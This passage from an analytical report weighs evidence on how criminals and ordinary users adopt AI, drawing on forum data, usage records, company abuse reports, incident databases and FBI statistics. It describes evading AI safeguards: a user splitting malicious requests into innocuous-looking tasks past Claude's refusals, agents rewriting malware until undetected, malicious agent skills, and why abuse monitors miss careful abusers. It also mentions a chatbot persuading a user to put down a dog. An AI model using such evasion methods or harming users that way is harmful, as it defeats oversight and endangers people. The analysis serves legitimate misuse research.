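The 18-month figure could easily be due to chance. If three mentions fall at random within 38 months, the first will come after month 18 about one time in seven. The 27-month delay would be much harder to explain by chance if the five mentions were independent, but they may not be, because all five were comments and several could have come from one conversation.

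Even a real delay would only measure the time between discussion in one community and discussion in another, not the lead time before harm. It also isn't clear that ideas flow from one community to the next. Nearly 72% of users posted in only one stage, and the bank and laundering communities shared less than a third as many members as chance would predict.

### When talk and use diverge

Thread counts are easy to plot but can mislead as a measure of adoption, because people may stop discussing a method while still using it. In the CrimeBB data, threads about automated article writing peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined steadily. After reading the threads, the researchers attributed the decline to the technique's success rather than to search spammers losing interest. Members had swapped tips while the method was new and had less to discuss once it worked.

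Bass's adoption model shows how far thread counts could mislead about uptake. Suppose that every member starts one thread when they take up a method and never mentions it again. The number of new threads each month then tracks the number of new users, not the total. With parameter values typical of consumer products, new adoptions peak when 46% of eventual users have adopted. After that, the monthly count of new threads falls while the total number of users more than doubles.

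That explanation for the decline is uncertain. Income from search spam was also falling, so some people may have stopped discussing automated articles because they had stopped making them. Threads about dark AI declined similarly after early 2024, apparently because the products disappointed people, whereas the decline in discussion of automated articles probably reflects their success.

| Subject | What talk did | What probably happened to use |
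|---|---|---|
| Automated articles | Early peak, then steady decline | Became routine for many; some may have quit |
| Dark AI products | Bursts of interest, then decline | Many sign-ups, few reported successes |
| Deepfakes in company fraud | Mostly comments on news reports | Unknown; any serious users were elsewhere |
| Coding assistants | Rise, steepest from January 2026 | Wide adoption, mostly by skilled members |

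Criminals sometimes use AI in attacks before forums discuss it, so forum discussion can come too late to serve as a warning. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with AI help, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026). Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes how a forum administrator later posted about what was apparently the same attack, and other members began discussing it.

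The volume of talk can also mislead. Extending the CrimeBB sample by seven months added 77,395 threads, about four times the earlier monthly rate, though wider data collection may account for part of that. The threads researchers read closely showed a real increase in coding, but nothing like a fourfold increase in successful crime.

### Who is missing from the forums

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about closed groups, state-backed hackers or criminals who work alone. The researchers argue that a profitable method would have led to guides and products for sale on the open forums, as earlier ones did. That argument is reasonable for methods that people can package, but less convincing for a gang with a good fraud technique and no reason to attract competitors.

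Dupont and colleagues had better access, but their sample is small and far from random. They chose 163 threads from 12,707 that an AI search tool returned. They also left out threads on making pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery, which they judged peripheral to how innovations spread among cybercriminals. Image and video counts suggest that this was one of the first areas where abusers adopted AI, so studies of hacking forums can make illicit users look slower to adopt it than they were.

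Some of the people posting on criminal forums aren't criminals. Police officers and security analysts join under false identities and have to post regularly to seem genuine, as Dupont and colleagues point out. Nobody knows how much of the talk about AI comes from them.

Forum members have reasons to mislead. Sellers call old software "AI-enabled" to attract buyers, and experienced hackers may mock AI because it threatens their status and income. Sophos, a security company, could not confirm many of the claims it collected and warned that some criminals may be experimenting without posting.

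### Security firms' claims of rapid uptake

Many security companies describe a much faster change. Flashpoint (2026) counted 362,000 AI-related mentions in criminal discussions in November 2025 and more than 6 million in December. It interpreted this 1,500% rise as a sign that criminals were moving from experiments to routine use. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) states its claim in the title, though its opening example is a failed attack on a Mexican water utility. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, covered similar claims from the security firm Halcyon about a surge in AI crime tools. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Deepfake as a service' sees 39% spike in dark web conversations*, linked this increase to expert fears of more "fake boss" scams.

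The number of criminals using AI is very unlikely to have grown sixteenfold between November and December. A few automated accounts reposting the same adverts, or a new source of data, could produce such a jump in mentions. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reported that Flashpoint had found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts from the first half of the year, or about 3.7 million a month. That average is well over a third below the December figure, but the two are not comparable, because the average covers only toolkits and the December figure covers AI-related mentions in general. Measuring a trend would require a fixed definition and a fixed set of sources.

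Security companies such as Flashpoint sell protection, so they profit when customers are worried. But they also see private channels and live attacks that academics don't. Flashpoint claims that much of the criminal tooling has moved out of public view. If true, this would explain why open forums look quiet, but it is hard for outsiders to check.

Companies' accounts of criminal uptake differ. ReliaQuest says that effective offensive AI is still expensive and unreliable to build, so sellers on the underground market mostly offer access to existing tools. Sophos found only a limited number of criminals using generative AI for deception, although it has seen more offers to hire AI specialists since January 2026. The timing of that increase fits the spread of coding assistants in the CrimeBB data.

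Universities also benefit from striking claims, whether these overstate or understate AI use. Dupont and colleagues cite a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that attributed AI use to 80% of ransomware, which security professionals quickly debunked. The University of Edinburgh's headline, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, understates AI use, since the study it describes found AI well established in search spam and, from 2026, in ordinary coding. Collier had also argued for years that the underground rarely innovates, so the study's main conclusion suited a theory he had helped to build. Still, others can check the study's method, and licensed researchers can use the same archive, which is a good reason to give it more weight than a company's unexplained total.

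### Evidence since July 2026

The most useful later figures come from the security company Bitsight, which tracked 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Pogorelec reports these changes over the period:

| Subject | Change in mentions |
|---|---|
| Vibe coding | More than doubled |
| AI agents and related technology | +67% |
| AI in general | +45% |
| Phishing | −8.5% |
| Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT | −8.7% |
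| Ransomware | −49% |

The rise in coding and the decline in dark AI (first and fifth rows) continue trends from the CrimeBB study. The growth in talk about agents is newer and could matter a great deal if it reflects use. One seller advertised an autonomous program that looks for weaknesses in other people's systems and charges the cost to stolen AI accounts. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines.

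New dark AI products keep appearing despite the decline in talk. In August, *'MessiahGPT' AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) described one that the security company Trellix had found on sale. The advert shows only that the seller hoped for customers. In late October, *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) reported that the criminal AI economy had become less about building sophisticated systems and more about sharing tools, prompts and access for existing kinds of fraud.

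The latest claim of rapid growth comes from Russia. *Дипфейки и джейлбрейк* (Третьяк, 2026) reported on 26 November that, according to the company RED Security, demand for AI crime tools on underground forums had risen about fivefold in a year. RED Security had analysed more than 700,000 adverts from October 2025 to October 2026. Adverts are better evidence of what people want to sell than of what anyone buys, and a seller who gets no response may post the same advert again.

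None of these later sources measures successful crimes, so they don't overturn the finding that novices had gained little by July. Counts of mentions can also be a poor guide to criminal activity. Bitsight's count for ransomware fell by almost half in about six months, but police action and a move to closed channels probably explain part of the drop, so ransomware itself may not have fallen by half.

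## Usage records and surveys of ordinary users and hobbyists

The forum evidence suggests that criminals took up coding assistants at about the same time as everyone else, but it doesn't measure everyone else's use. AI companies' usage records can provide that measurement, and surveys also reach people who rarely or never use AI.

### ChatGPT's early and later users

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming, covers the service from its launch to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults were using it. To study what people used it for, the team randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The sample includes only logged-in adults on consumer plans.

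United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* explains how researchers studied messages without anyone on the team reading them. Software removed personal information, and a language model then sorted each message by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers checked the model's sorting against human judgement on a set of public chat logs. To compare people in different occupations, they sent pre-approved queries to a "data clean room", a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

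Most use was mundane. Practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. An article in Harvard Business Review had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but it relied on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora. People who post about their chatbots are evidently not typical users, and the same may well be true of people who post on crime forums.

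Harvard Gazette (2025) puts ChatGPT's total at 2.6 billion messages a day, so the 0.4% that are role-play still amount to about 10 million of them.

ChatGPT's first users were mostly men, judging by their names. In early 2023, about 80% of weekly users had typically masculine names. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the share of users with typically feminine names, among those whose names could be classified, rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. The age gap narrowed more slowly, and people aged 18 to 25 still sent 46% of adults' messages in the study. By May 2025, adoption was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

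Non-work messages rose from 53% of all ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to 73% a year later. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from people who already had accounts and had started using ChatGPT for more things. Forecasts that classify early adopters by what they first do with a tool may therefore be unreliable, because the same people may use it quite differently a year later.

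More recent data show the same tendency. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users, with people over 35 sending a growing share of messages in nearly every country. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from late September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. New features also change what people use ChatGPT for. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%.

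### Programmers first on Claude

Anthropic publishes similar records for its chatbot, Claude, in its Economic Index series. The March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) compared a week of conversations from February with a sample from the previous November. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of use, down from 24%. Anthropic also estimates what American workers earn for the kind of task in each conversation, and the average estimate fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour.

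Anthropic interprets this as an ordinary adoption curve, in which early users favour a few valuable tasks such as coding and later users take on many different kinds. The tasks with the most long-standing users included AI research and managing code, while those with the newest users included writing haikus and checking sports scores.

Anthropic found that people who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that people's use of ChatGPT became more personal over time. OpenAI followed the same groups over time, which is better evidence about habits. Anthropic compared different people at one moment and couldn't see anyone who had signed up a year earlier and since left. If people who mostly had personal conversations were more likely to leave, the remaining users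 would have a lower share of personal conversations even if nobody's habits had changed.

For the newest edition, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously and found that personal use rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. This increase is about twice the rise Anthropic had reported in March. Anyone who compared a Tuesday with a later Sunday could mistake the weekly pattern for a large shift in adoption.

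Anthropic also linked its records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Only 12% were women, and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Anthropic warns that the respondents aren't representative, because the survey excluded infrequent users and some people were probably more willing to respond than others. Even so, Claude's regular users in 2026 seem to have more in common with ChatGPT's users in early 2023 than with ChatGPT's users now, so there is no single population of "AI users" to compare with the criminals.

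### What surveys of workers and firms count

Usage records cover one company's customers, while surveys can cover a whole country. But American surveys taken within a few months of each other give adoption rates from 13% to 78%.

| Who answered | What counted as adoption | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms (Census Bureau) | The firm uses AI in any business function | End of 2025 | About 18% of firms |
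| Workers (Real-Time Population Survey) | The person uses generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% of workers |
| Executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | The firm has adopted AI | November 2025 | Firms employing 78% of the labour force |
| Employees (Gallup) | The person uses AI at work at all | February 2026 | 50% of employees |
| Employees (Gallup) | The person uses AI at work every day | February 2026 | 13% of employees |

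*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) brings together the first three surveys. According to TechInformed, Allen's reasons for the differences in their results include the unit each survey counts, the wording of the questions, and the possibility that some people give the answer they think sounds best.

The choice of unit could account for nearly all of the difference. Suppose there are ten firms, two with 400 workers each and eight with 25 each. If only the two large firms adopt AI, 20% of firms have adopted it, but 80% of workers work for an adopter. If half the workers at those two firms use it, so do 40% of all workers. These three percentages, all from the same ten firms, are close to the real ones. The Census Bureau does find more adoption among large firms, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

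Changes in a survey's wording can also make trends hard to measure. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used a chatbot only in its accounts department could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. Adoption had grown by 68% in the year before the change, but the new figures can't be used to continue that trend. Under the new question, the rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

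The Real-Time Population Survey has asked individuals about generative AI every quarter since August 2024, according to the Federal Reserve. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, ten percentage points more than a year before. Deming notes that personal computers and the internet spread more slowly over the same number of years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use at work or at home at 62% by May 2026, though only a quarter of users reported using the tools daily. One survey shows use at work declining, while Gallup's and Bick and colleagues' show it still growing towards 50%. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) draws on the Real-Time Population Survey to examine how workers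 use generative AI in their jobs.

The early users look much like Rogers's educated early adopters and skew strongly male. Brookings reports more use among Americans with higher education and less among those of retirement age. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 100,000 workers in 11 occupations around the start of 2024 and linked their answers to national registers. Half had used ChatGPT. Workers who were young, less experienced or high achievers were more likely to have used it, and men especially so. Many of those who had not used it cited their employers' restrictions or a lack of training.

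Their follow-up, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found that 83% of workers used AI chatbots where employers encouraged it and 47% where they didn't. Employers may have encouraged it mainly in jobs where chatbots are useful, so encouragement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap still fits the idea that compliance rules hold lawful users back more than lack of interest does. The two economists also found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. Criminal adoption could similarly rise without a visible change in crime, since half a workforce can adopt a tool without a visible change in pay.

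Even with these restrictions, lawful users took up AI fairly quickly. Gallup's figure for any use of AI at work had reached 21% by the second quarter of 2023, within about seven months of ChatGPT's release, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of those people were surely using older kinds of AI, but it is still hard to argue that only spammers and fraudsters were using chatbots in that period while office workers held off.

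### AI Dungeon and the public chat logs

Hobbyists were using language models before any of these surveys took place. AI Dungeon, released in 2019, is a text adventure in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. In mid-2020 its maker, Latitude, began offering a version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, which few members of the public could use directly. Its players were therefore among the first large groups outside AI companies to use a model of that quality, more than two years before ChatGPT.

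Many AI Dungeon players wanted sex scenes. In April 2021 a security researcher found a flaw that exposed private stories, examined about 188,000 adventures from a few days that month, and classed nearly a third as sexually explicit. Most such fiction isn't illicit, but OpenAI had also found through its monitoring that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and Latitude introduced a filter to stop them. The filter also caught innocent stories, and many players were furious about this and about the prospect of staff reading their private games.

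Abusers were thus present early, among a much larger number of people playing a game. The company could identify them only by inspecting what players wrote. Counting sign-ups would not have identified them, and neither would measuring the share of explicit stories, because most explicit stories involved no abuse.

Public chat logs also contain far more sexual material than OpenAI's records suggest. For WildChat, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT's models through a public website to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, and automatic filters flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. People didn't need an account, which must have appealed to anyone who preferred not to make such requests under their own name. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research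 on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public datasets lean towards casual use. It proposes letting outside researchers design studies that Anthropic then runs on its own records, and three groups have tried this.

### Half of one service, a sliver of another

Role-play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages in 2025, but about half of all use of open-weight models on another service.

OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of models so that developers can switch between them. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed its records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that went through open-weight models, and programming for 15–20%. More than 80% of the tokens for Claude, a closed model on the same service, concerned programming and technology, and very few concerned role-play.

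OpenRouter ran a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, taken from users who had accepted a discount in return for sharing data, and the researchers never saw the text. The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. It labelled nearly 60% of role-play tokens as role-playing games and 15.4% as adult content. The adult share is probably too low, because some stories may introduce adult content only after the first 1,000 characters.

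Aubakirova and colleagues suggest two reasons why role-players favour open-weight models: weaker content filters and lower prices. They didn't have the text of the conversations, so they couldn't check how often closed models had refused a request. Their evidence on price is somewhat better. For most of the period, people used xAI's models overwhelmingly for programming, which often accounted for more than 80% of tokens. In late November 2025, xAI was giving a model away through some consumer apps, which made it free to a different set of people, and role-play, technology and academic questions all gained noticeably.

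Users also moved between models during 2025. In May, closed models handled about 70% of role-play tokens on OpenRouter. By late that year their share had fallen to 42%, while the share handled by open-weight models from outside China had grown from 22% to 43%. A researcher with access only to the closed models' records would have seen role-play become less important, though it was still a very large category across the whole service.

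This sorting can be strong. Suppose that 100,000 people use AI and 1,000 of them, or 1%, want role-play. If a large service refuses many of their requests and 900 of them leave for a small permissive service with 1,000 other users, they make up about 47% of the small service's users.

| | Role-players | Other users | Role-players' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, guarded service | 100 | 98,000 | 0.1% |
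| Small, permissive service | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |

Neither service's records come close to the true figure for role-play. Depending on which service's records they used, a writer could confidently report that hardly anyone wants role-play or that it is what people really use AI for.

The absolute amounts of role-play on OpenRouter and ChatGPT may be close. Ten leading makers of open-weight models accounted for about 34 trillion tokens on OpenRouter over 13 months. If 52% of those were role-play and a typical request used 5,000 tokens, people were making about nine million role-play requests a day, compared with ChatGPT's 10 million messages. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because 5,000 tokens is roughly the average for all requests, and programming requests are much longer than others. Still, it suggests that role-play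 could make up about half of open-weight use on OpenRouter and almost none of ChatGPT use, even if the amount of role-play on each is similar.

The same sorting would apply to abusers, probably more strongly, because providers ban them as well as refusing their requests. Tighter guardrails on one service could halve its abuse figures while the people responsible continued on other services. OpenRouter's mix of models also keeps changing. Open-weight models had about a third of its traffic in late 2025, and Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts their share at 69% in a later snapshot.

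### The rush to personal agents

In late January 2026, hobbyists rushed to install OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use its owner's computer, email and messaging apps to do tasks unattended. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, had released it under another name two months earlier. Within days it had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, though stars are bookmarks and show interest rather than use.

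Security failures followed almost immediately. Some owners left their agent's control panel open to the internet, where strangers could read private conversations and copy the keys to paid AI accounts. Users could also download add-ons, called skills, from a public directory. The security company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills in early February and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. Most of the malicious skills came from a single campaign to steal passwords and other data.

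Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened in the same week as the rush and soon advertised 1.5 million members. The security company Wiz then found an exposed Moltbook database that showed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Any adoption curve drawn from the membership count would have overstated the number of people by nearly two orders of magnitude, and outsiders learned this only because the database was exposed.

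The CrimeBB threads showed that criminals had been slower to take up agents. Their first large-scale involvement with OpenClaw seems to have been stealing from hobbyists who used it. They could do this without autonomous agents of their own because anyone could upload to a directory the hobbyists used, and the hobbyists had given a program broad access to what they owned.

### Whether hobbyists give a better warning

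OpenClaw is a good example of why hobbyists are worth watching. They adopt early, publish their code, and complain in public when something goes wrong, and most have no reason to hide. Anyone who followed them that winter would have learned within weeks that ordinary people would give agents far too much access, and that thieves would notice. A company planning to release an agent to millions of customers could have used that information. Criminal forums contained much less about the subject at the time.

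AI Dungeon also gave a reasonable preview of the kinds of use to come, since sexual role-play and attempts to get abusive text out of a model have both persisted. But it was a very poor guide to how common those uses would be. A forecaster who assumed in 2021 that a third of all chatbot use would be sexually explicit would have far overestimated the share found in ChatGPT's records.

The main objection to treating hobbyists' interest as a warning of harm is that they try nearly everything, so their interest alone would give many false alarms. They also differ from later users. A programmer who runs an agent on a spare computer can recover from a mistake that would ruin a small business, and may never attempt the kind of fraud that a criminal would think of immediately.

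Whether early users keep using a model may be more informative than whether they try it. Aubakirova and colleagues tracked how many users of each model returned in later months. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, were still active five months later, well above the rate for later starters. For some other models, including Llama 4 Maverick, no group of starters stayed in large numbers. The researchers interpret lasting use as a sign that a model has made some task practical for the first time. Tracking retention could remove many of the false alarms, but it would take several months and would not show who finds the model useful.

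Hobbyists seem to be a better early signal than criminals of how a new kind of product will fail, but a worse one of how many people will misuse it. Estimating that number requires finding the misuse itself, and ordinary usage records are badly suited to that.

### What the logs leave out

Models that people run on their own machines leave no central record. Small models' share of use on OpenRouter has been falling, but Aubakirova and colleagues point out that these are the models people most often run themselves, so their total use may have grown. Anyone who wants an unfiltered model and total privacy has good reason to run one locally. Usage records therefore miss the setting where hobbyists and abusers are most likely to be.

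Company records also have gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding product Codex, so it probably understates technical work. OpenAI's analysis of how use deepens after sign-up excludes banned users and anyone under 18. These exclusions make sense for studying ordinary customers, but as OpenAI gets better at catching abusers, fewer of them will appear in such figures. Excluding minors also leaves out any who make sexual images of classmates, one of the harms that worry schools.

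Even usage records that covered every chat wouldn't reveal users' intent. Editing is one of the most common things people ask ChatGPT to do, and if a fraudster pastes in an email about an overdue invoice and asks for better English, a classifier will label the request as editing. Business email compromise is a crime because of who sends the message and where the money goes, and neither appears in the chat.

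Small percentages can also represent large groups. OpenAI's study reports topic shares to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. A category containing 0.04% of a billion users would round to zero but include 400,000 people, more than ten times the membership of most criminal communities that researchers have studied closely.

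## Abuse reports, incident collections and crime statistics

Usage records rarely show what a person meant to do, so AI companies search separately for people misusing their services and publish some of the cases they find. Others come out later, when victims go to a journalist or the police. These sources are closer to harm than forum posts are, but victims often can't tell which AI tool a criminal used, if any.

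### What the companies found in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Their operators included suspected state-backed hackers, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals.

One Russian espionage operation used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite it until they no longer did. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In Mali, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build the national intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic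 banned the account, but the platform runs on local models, so the ban didn't affect it.

The report also has some evidence about who adopted autonomous AI attacks first. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-backed group that used AI to carry out such attacks. By August 2026, it had found the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of the set-up. This fits Collier and Clayton's view that criminals borrow methods that others have developed, although the nine-month lag is much shorter than those in their examples. The lag is a rough estimate, because the first group Anthropic caught may not have been the first to try.

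Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and CyberScoop opened its coverage with a similar claim. That is hard to reconcile with the forum evidence, in which novices gained little, but not all the attackers in these cases were novices. One ShinyHunters affiliate ran ten servers that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, and also built a shop for stolen card data. The cases are good evidence that a capable criminal can now do a team's work alone, but much weaker evidence that a beginner can.

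OpenAI's reports describe a more modest change. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found people adding AI to their existing methods, including a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. In the cases covered by *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less foreign. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that abusers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models for different parts of an operation, so no single company can see all of it.

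Google has a somewhat wider view because its security staff also investigate break-ins at other organisations. In February, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) from Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had become more productive at research, deception and writing malware. The next edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in May, described "industrial-scale" use of AI. Google also announced the first attack code that it believes someone developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the code widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page lists a later report on the move "from prompting to autonomy", which covers other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

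These accounts may differ partly because the companies have different customers. An unusually high proportion of Claude's users are programmers, so Anthropic is well placed to find hackers, while ChatGPT's much broader user base probably includes more romance scammers.

### Why most flags are false

Companies find many of these cases with automatic monitors, which struggle when abuse is rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations is abusive, and that a monitor catches 99% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. These figures are invented, and describe a very good monitor. Ten million conversations would give this result:

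| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 49,995 | 50,985 |

Only 1.9% of the flags identify actual abuse. Flags are also a poor measure of growth in abuse. If abuse doubled, flags would rise by less than 2%, from 50,985 to 51,970. An increase in the false-positive rate from 0.50% to 0.51% would raise them by almost the same amount.

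Judging whole accounts instead of single conversations greatly reduces the share of false alarms. Suppose each user has 20 conversations, 1 user in 10,000 is abusive in all of them, and the company investigates anyone with at least three flags. If false flags fall at random, about 43% of the people it investigates are abusers. The real figure would be lower, because a crime novelist or a security researcher may set off the monitor repeatedly. This method also misses a teenager who makes one fake nude of a classmate, so it detects persistent operations more reliably than occasional abusers.

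Careful abusers can avoid flags too. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development. A monitor that checked each conversation separately could easily have left most of them unflagged.

Companies then choose which confirmed cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Choosing cases this way makes sense for warning other defenders, but it produces a poor basis for an adoption curve. A company has little reason to write about the tenth scam network to polish its English with a chatbot, even though that case would be good evidence of wide uptake.

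Anthropic separately analyzed a larger sample of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found them through automatic safeguards and its own investigations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware. The share among all cybercriminals on Claude may well be lower, because requests for malware are much easier to spot than requests to polish an email.

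### What reaches the incident collections

Researchers outside the companies mostly rely on news reports. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024 by searching manually and with a program that scans social media, blogs and news sites. Nearly nine in ten involved people exploiting the ordinary capabilities of AI systems, such as imitating a voice. The rest were attacks on the systems, almost all by researchers looking for weaknesses. Most of the misuse took very little technical skill.

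| Goal | Share |
|---|---|
| Influencing opinion | 26.5% |
| Making money from products or content | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 18.1% |
| Research and testing | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 6.4% |
| Cyberattacks | 1.2% |

These percentages come from a table of 249 uses of a tactic, although Marchal and colleagues describe them as shares of cases, so a case that combined three tactics counts three times. Non-consensual intimate imagery accounts for about 9% of that total, whereas pornography made up 96% of the deepfake videos Deeptrace counted in 2019. Both figures can be right, because one site full of celebrity videos might add thousands of items to a census of videos but produce only one news story.

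The larger review, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), sorted 499 generative AI incidents from two public databases by what had gone wrong. The table shows the five most common problems, and an incident can appear in more than one row.

| Problem | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 | 17% |
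| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% |
| False statements by the model | 56 | 11% |
| Output that broke the norms of its setting | 36 | 7% |

Most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subject of a deepfake. An earlier review of 639 incidents, covering AI of all kinds, found mostly unintended harm to the systems' users. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, since malicious use was the leading problem for images, video and audio but not for text. However, journalists' interest in deepfakes would produce the same pattern.

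Some of the coding also required guesswork. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst. They recorded serious harm in a case where a chatbot persuaded its user to put down a dog, though they didn't know whether the dog was beyond help.

Press attention can greatly distort such collections. If 100 deepfakes of politicians each had a 50% chance of making the news, and 10,000 small voice-cloning frauds each had a 0.1% chance, a collection would contain about 50 political cases and ten frauds. Political deepfakes would make up 83% of the collection but only 1% of actual cases. Li and colleagues warn that sensational and familiar subjects are probably over-reported. They also note that both databases list single events, so the databases rarely include harm that builds up slowly.

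Press attention also changes over time. If the number of frauds rose from 100 to 400 while the chance of a news story fell from 20% to 4%, because editors had already run several, the collection would show a fall from 20 cases to 16. Incident collections are therefore much better for detecting new kinds of misuse than for measuring their growth. By March 2024, the cases gathered by Marchal and colleagues already included paid "undressing" services, cloned voices and faked video calls, well before any official count of AI-related crime in the United States.

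### AI in the official fraud figures

That official count began in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 "AI related" complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $893 million. The center received 1,008,597 complaints in all, with losses of $20.9 billion, including $17.7 billion from fraud. AI-related losses were equal to about 5% of the fraud total, though a few came from crimes that the FBI lists separately from fraud, such as malware.

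| Crime | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints for that crime | AI-related losses | Share of losses for that crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
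| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 | 0% |

"AI related" means only that the complaint contains a reference to AI. Someone who lost money on a fake offer of shares in an AI company would count, even if the fraudster used no AI. Sundriyal and colleagues cite the same figure as complaints "involving AI-enabled fraud", which is a stronger claim than the definition supports. The FBI's breakdown by crime is also incomplete, adding up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million.

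The opposite error, missing AI that was used, is probably larger, at least for email. Hao and colleagues estimated that AI had written about 14% of business email compromise messages by April 2025, yet only 0.5% of 2025 complaints about this crime mentioned AI. Victims have no good way to tell whether AI wrote a convincing email. People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but 14% of the AI-related ones, which could mean that older victims are less likely to suspect AI, or that criminals use it on them less often.

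AI-related investment losses were only a small part of the total, which the FBI takes as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the share would also be small if most investment fraud didn't involve AI.

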